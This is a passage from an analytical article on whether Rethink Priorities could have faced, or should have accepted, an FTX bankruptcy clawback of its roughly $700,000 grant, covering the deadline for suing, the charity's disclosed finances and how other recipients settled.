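RP received some of its money "indirectly", and the law gives indirect recipients slightly more protection. Under section 550, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, an estate can recover a cancelled payment from the first recipient or any later one. However, a later recipient can keep money it took for value, in good faith and without knowing that the payment could be cancelled. The value does not have to go to the bankrupt company. For example, if another charity had used FTX money to commission a report from RP, RP could have argued that the report was the value. RP would have had a much weaker case if the charity had simply passed on a gift.

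RP may not have been the first recipient of the $700,000. At least one of the FTX Foundation's legal entities, FTX Philanthropy, was apparently not among the bankrupt companies. If the grant passed through that entity, RP was a later recipient. "Indirectly" could then describe the Future Fund's own grants, even if RP received nothing through another charity.

An organisation that only passes money along may not count as a recipient. The American Bankruptcy Institute summarised a 2018 case in which a court found that a university was not liable as the first recipient because it was a "mere conduit" for a foundation. RP might have tried this argument for money it handled for sponsored projects, but those projects were not separate legal entities, so RP probably had too much control over the money for the argument to work.

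### The deadline for suing

Section 546 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code generally gives an estate two years to sue from the court's "order for relief". In a voluntary bankruptcy like FTX's, the filing itself counts as that order, so the deadline was 11 November 2024. The deadline also applies to suits under state law, so the longer state periods did not give the estate more time.

*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post written for grant recipients, noted that the estate could have sought an extension but apparently had not. Recipients should therefore be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed a tolling agreement, which suspends the deadline while the two sides negotiate. Neither a letter demanding the money nor talks that followed one suspended the deadline.

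If the known grant is correctly dated to March 2022, even the ordinary four-year state-law period ended in March 2026. State law allows some extra time where a creditor could not have discovered an intentional fraud earlier, but it is hard to see who would use that against RP.

### What Rethink Priorities disclosed

Wildeford and colleagues said in their statement of 23 November 2022 that RP's lawyers were looking into clawbacks of money from "FTX-related sources". They said they knew of no other significant legal exposure for RP or its staff, and offered to tell other worried organisations how RP was responding. They did not say whether RP would hold back any unspent FTX money in the meantime.

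In Rethink Priorities' end-of-year review, Zhang wrote that the General Longtermism team had runway to the end of 2023 "from non-FTX sources". So someone at RP had worked out how long the team could last without FTX money. RP may have done this because it had decided not to spend what was left of that money, but it would also have done so if it had already spent the grant or simply wanted to reassure staff and donors.

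The year-end balances are inconclusive. RP held about $2.0 million restricted to longtermism, and the team needed roughly $850,000 to reach the end of 2023. Even if the balance included the whole FTX grant, unspent, the other $1.3 million or so would have been enough for the team if other projects did not need it.

RP gave its fullest account of the risk in its *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* for 2022, issued on 21 July 2023. After consulting its lawyers, RP's management and board did "not believe there is a significant risk that funds will be rescinded". RP had received no clawback notice from the court, a government agency or anyone representing them, and it made no write-down.

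The same accounts are fairly good evidence that RP had no formal reserve. In a note on liquidity, RP stated that all its financial assets were available for general spending at the end of 2022, apart from a monthly limit on withdrawals from one savings account. US accounting rules also require a charity to disclose money that its board has set aside for a particular purpose, and the accounts list none. RP could still have decided informally to leave some money unspent. The liquidity note doesn't rule that out, because it counts even donor-restricted money as available.

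RP didn't explain why it thought the risk was low. Its view looks optimistic on the statute alone, because the known grant was recent, came from an organisation rather than a person, and gave FTX nothing of value in return. RP's lawyers may have been relying on the rules for later recipients, or on the cost to the estate of pursuing a mid-sized charity. They do not seem to have billed RP for much work in 2022, when its legal fees were $18,040, compared with $17,170 in 2021. However, the bill for November and December may have arrived later, or somebody may have given the advice for free.

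### What repayment would have cost

RP could have afforded to return $700,000, but not easily. At the end of 2022 it had net assets of $10.4 million, but donors had restricted $7.6 million of that. If RP had already spent the FTX grant, it could not have repaid it with money given for insect welfare. The repayment would have had to come from RP's $2,754,474 in unrestricted net assets and would have used about a quarter of them.

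| Repayment | Share of unrestricted net assets | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000 (half the known grant) | 13% | $2.40 million |
| $700,000 (the known grant) | 25% | $2.05 million |
| $2.3 million (if FTX gave a fifth of 2022 contributions) | 84% | $0.45 million |

At RP's 2022 rate of spending, the unrestricted money would have covered a little over four months. Repaying the known grant would have reduced that to about three. The undisclosed total matters because, if FTX-linked gifts had been as large as the hypothetical figure in the last row, a full clawback would have used up most of the money that RP was free to move between departments.

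### What probably happened after July 2023

The lack of a clawback notice by July 2023 is weak evidence that RP would not face a claim, because the estate still had 16 months to sue and was working through donations by size. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post for affected charities, summarised what a court-appointed examiner found in 2024. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They started with the largest and worked down, passing smaller ones to a second law firm. They thought the very smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. By the time of the examiner's findings, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them.

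RP's grant was about the size of a typical recovery. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for several effective altruist organisations, had paid the estate $26,786,503. If the $70 million includes that payment, the other nonprofits paid about $43 million, or roughly $850,000 each. The post's author also knew of many people and groups who had received clawback letters for grants under $50,000. RP's published grant was 14 times that amount, so the estate probably sent RP a letter too after RP's accounts came out.

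It is less clear whether the estate would have gone further. Its senior lawyers reportedly charged about $2,000 an hour, so 350 hours of their time would have cost as much as the whole grant. But the estate did sue over sums of this size. White counted more than thirty suits filed within a few days in November 2024, several of them against political committees and nonprofits that had received hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. One of the nonprofits, the conservative group One Nation, had received $15.5 million. These gifts were part of FTX's efforts to buy political influence and improve its reputation, and a research grant to RP would have been a less attractive target.

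RP did not report returning any FTX money in its leadership statement, end-of-year review or 2022 accounts. Those documents don't rule out a later settlement, which RP might not have announced. The estate had to file a proposed settlement on the public docket only if it exceeded a certain amount. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, settled in 2024 and prepared answers in case anyone asked about it, but nobody had asked by the time it wrote its update.

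However, FTX did file a notice covering GiveWell's $625,000 settlement, so a settlement of similar size with RP might also appear on the docket, and a lawsuit certainly would. The other places to look are RP's accounts and tax filings for 2023 and 2024, since a payment of several hundred thousand dollars would have been large enough to need explaining.

### What other recipients did

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems safe, quickly decided to return the $1.25 million it had received from FTX. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside until it could find a responsible way to return it. In 2024 it reported that it had paid the money to the FTX estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

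Effective Ventures returned an amount equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It kept some gifts from 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of the total. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, also returned its FTX money through a settlement.

GiveWell's case may be closer to RP's, at least in size. GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and New Venture Fund each repay half, less costs. GiveWell paid its share, $625,000, from unrestricted funds, and in return the charities it had supported no longer faced a clawback of that money. On similar terms, RP would have paid about $290,000 to settle over a $700,000 grant. But the estate could collect from two charities in GiveWell's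 case, so it might have asked RP for more.

These examples show that repayment was common, but they are a biased sample, because organisations have good reason to announce that they returned money and to stay quiet if they kept it.

### Whether charities should have returned the money

The moral case for returning the money does not depend on the legal deadline. FTX's executives had given away money they owed to customers, and an honest recipient has no better claim to stolen money than the person it was stolen from. In late 2022, customers did not know how much they would get back. McGrath (2025) quoted a campaigner for FTX customers who described two and a half years of "suicides, depression, divorces".

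This argument is strongest when the recipient still has the money. ARC called its decision "particularly straightforward" because it had not spent most of its grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. RP may well have been in that position, since it had built its megaproject work largely around the Future Fund. If the grant had gone on salaries, RP could repay it only with money from other donors, who had also done nothing wrong and had given to support research.

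Charities also had a practical reason to wait before returning the money. The estate announced a process for voluntary returns in late 2022, but *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned charities to get a written release from further claims first. Without one, a charity might return the money and then face a second demand for it. Setting the money aside was a sensible compromise for any charity that could afford to, because it could still repay customers if they turned out to need the money and otherwise spend it on its work.

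The case for returning the money weakened as customers recovered more. By May 2024 the estate owed about $11 billion and had recovered up to $16.3 billion, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024), so it could repay customers with interest. The $70 million collected from nonprofits was only about 0.4% of the total recovered, and RP's known grant would have been about 0.004%. Most of the improvement came from rising cryptocurrency prices and the sale of investments, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic. The estate began repaying customers in February 2025 and made further payments later that year.

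An anonymous post, *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*, went furthest in arguing for keeping the money. It pointed out that under FTX's plan any extra money would ultimately go towards government fines. It also suggested that a charity that repaid a grant might be able to join the other creditors and get the money back, which would make repaying it pointless. The second claim is doubtful. The author was not a lawyer, relied partly on answers from an AI chatbot, and conceded that a typical settlement would probably waive the charity's right to make such a claim. One commenter replied that a charity had probably given FTX nothing in exchange for its grant and so would have nothing to claim.

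For full repayment, the estate valued customers' holdings at November 2022 prices, when one bitcoin was worth about $17,000. By May 2024 it was worth more than $60,000, so a customer who had kept a bitcoin at FTX would get back the old dollar value plus interest and miss most of the gain. Returning a grant to the estate would not necessarily have made up the difference, because the plan set what customers received.

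On balance, RP had a strong moral reason to hold back any unspent FTX money in November 2022, when customers faced large losses. By mid-2024 the reason to hand it over was much weaker, at least if the aim was to help those customers. A charity that still felt uneasy about keeping its grant could instead give it to other charities. One person with a small grant waited until the deadline for suing had passed, then donated all of it, split between GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty.
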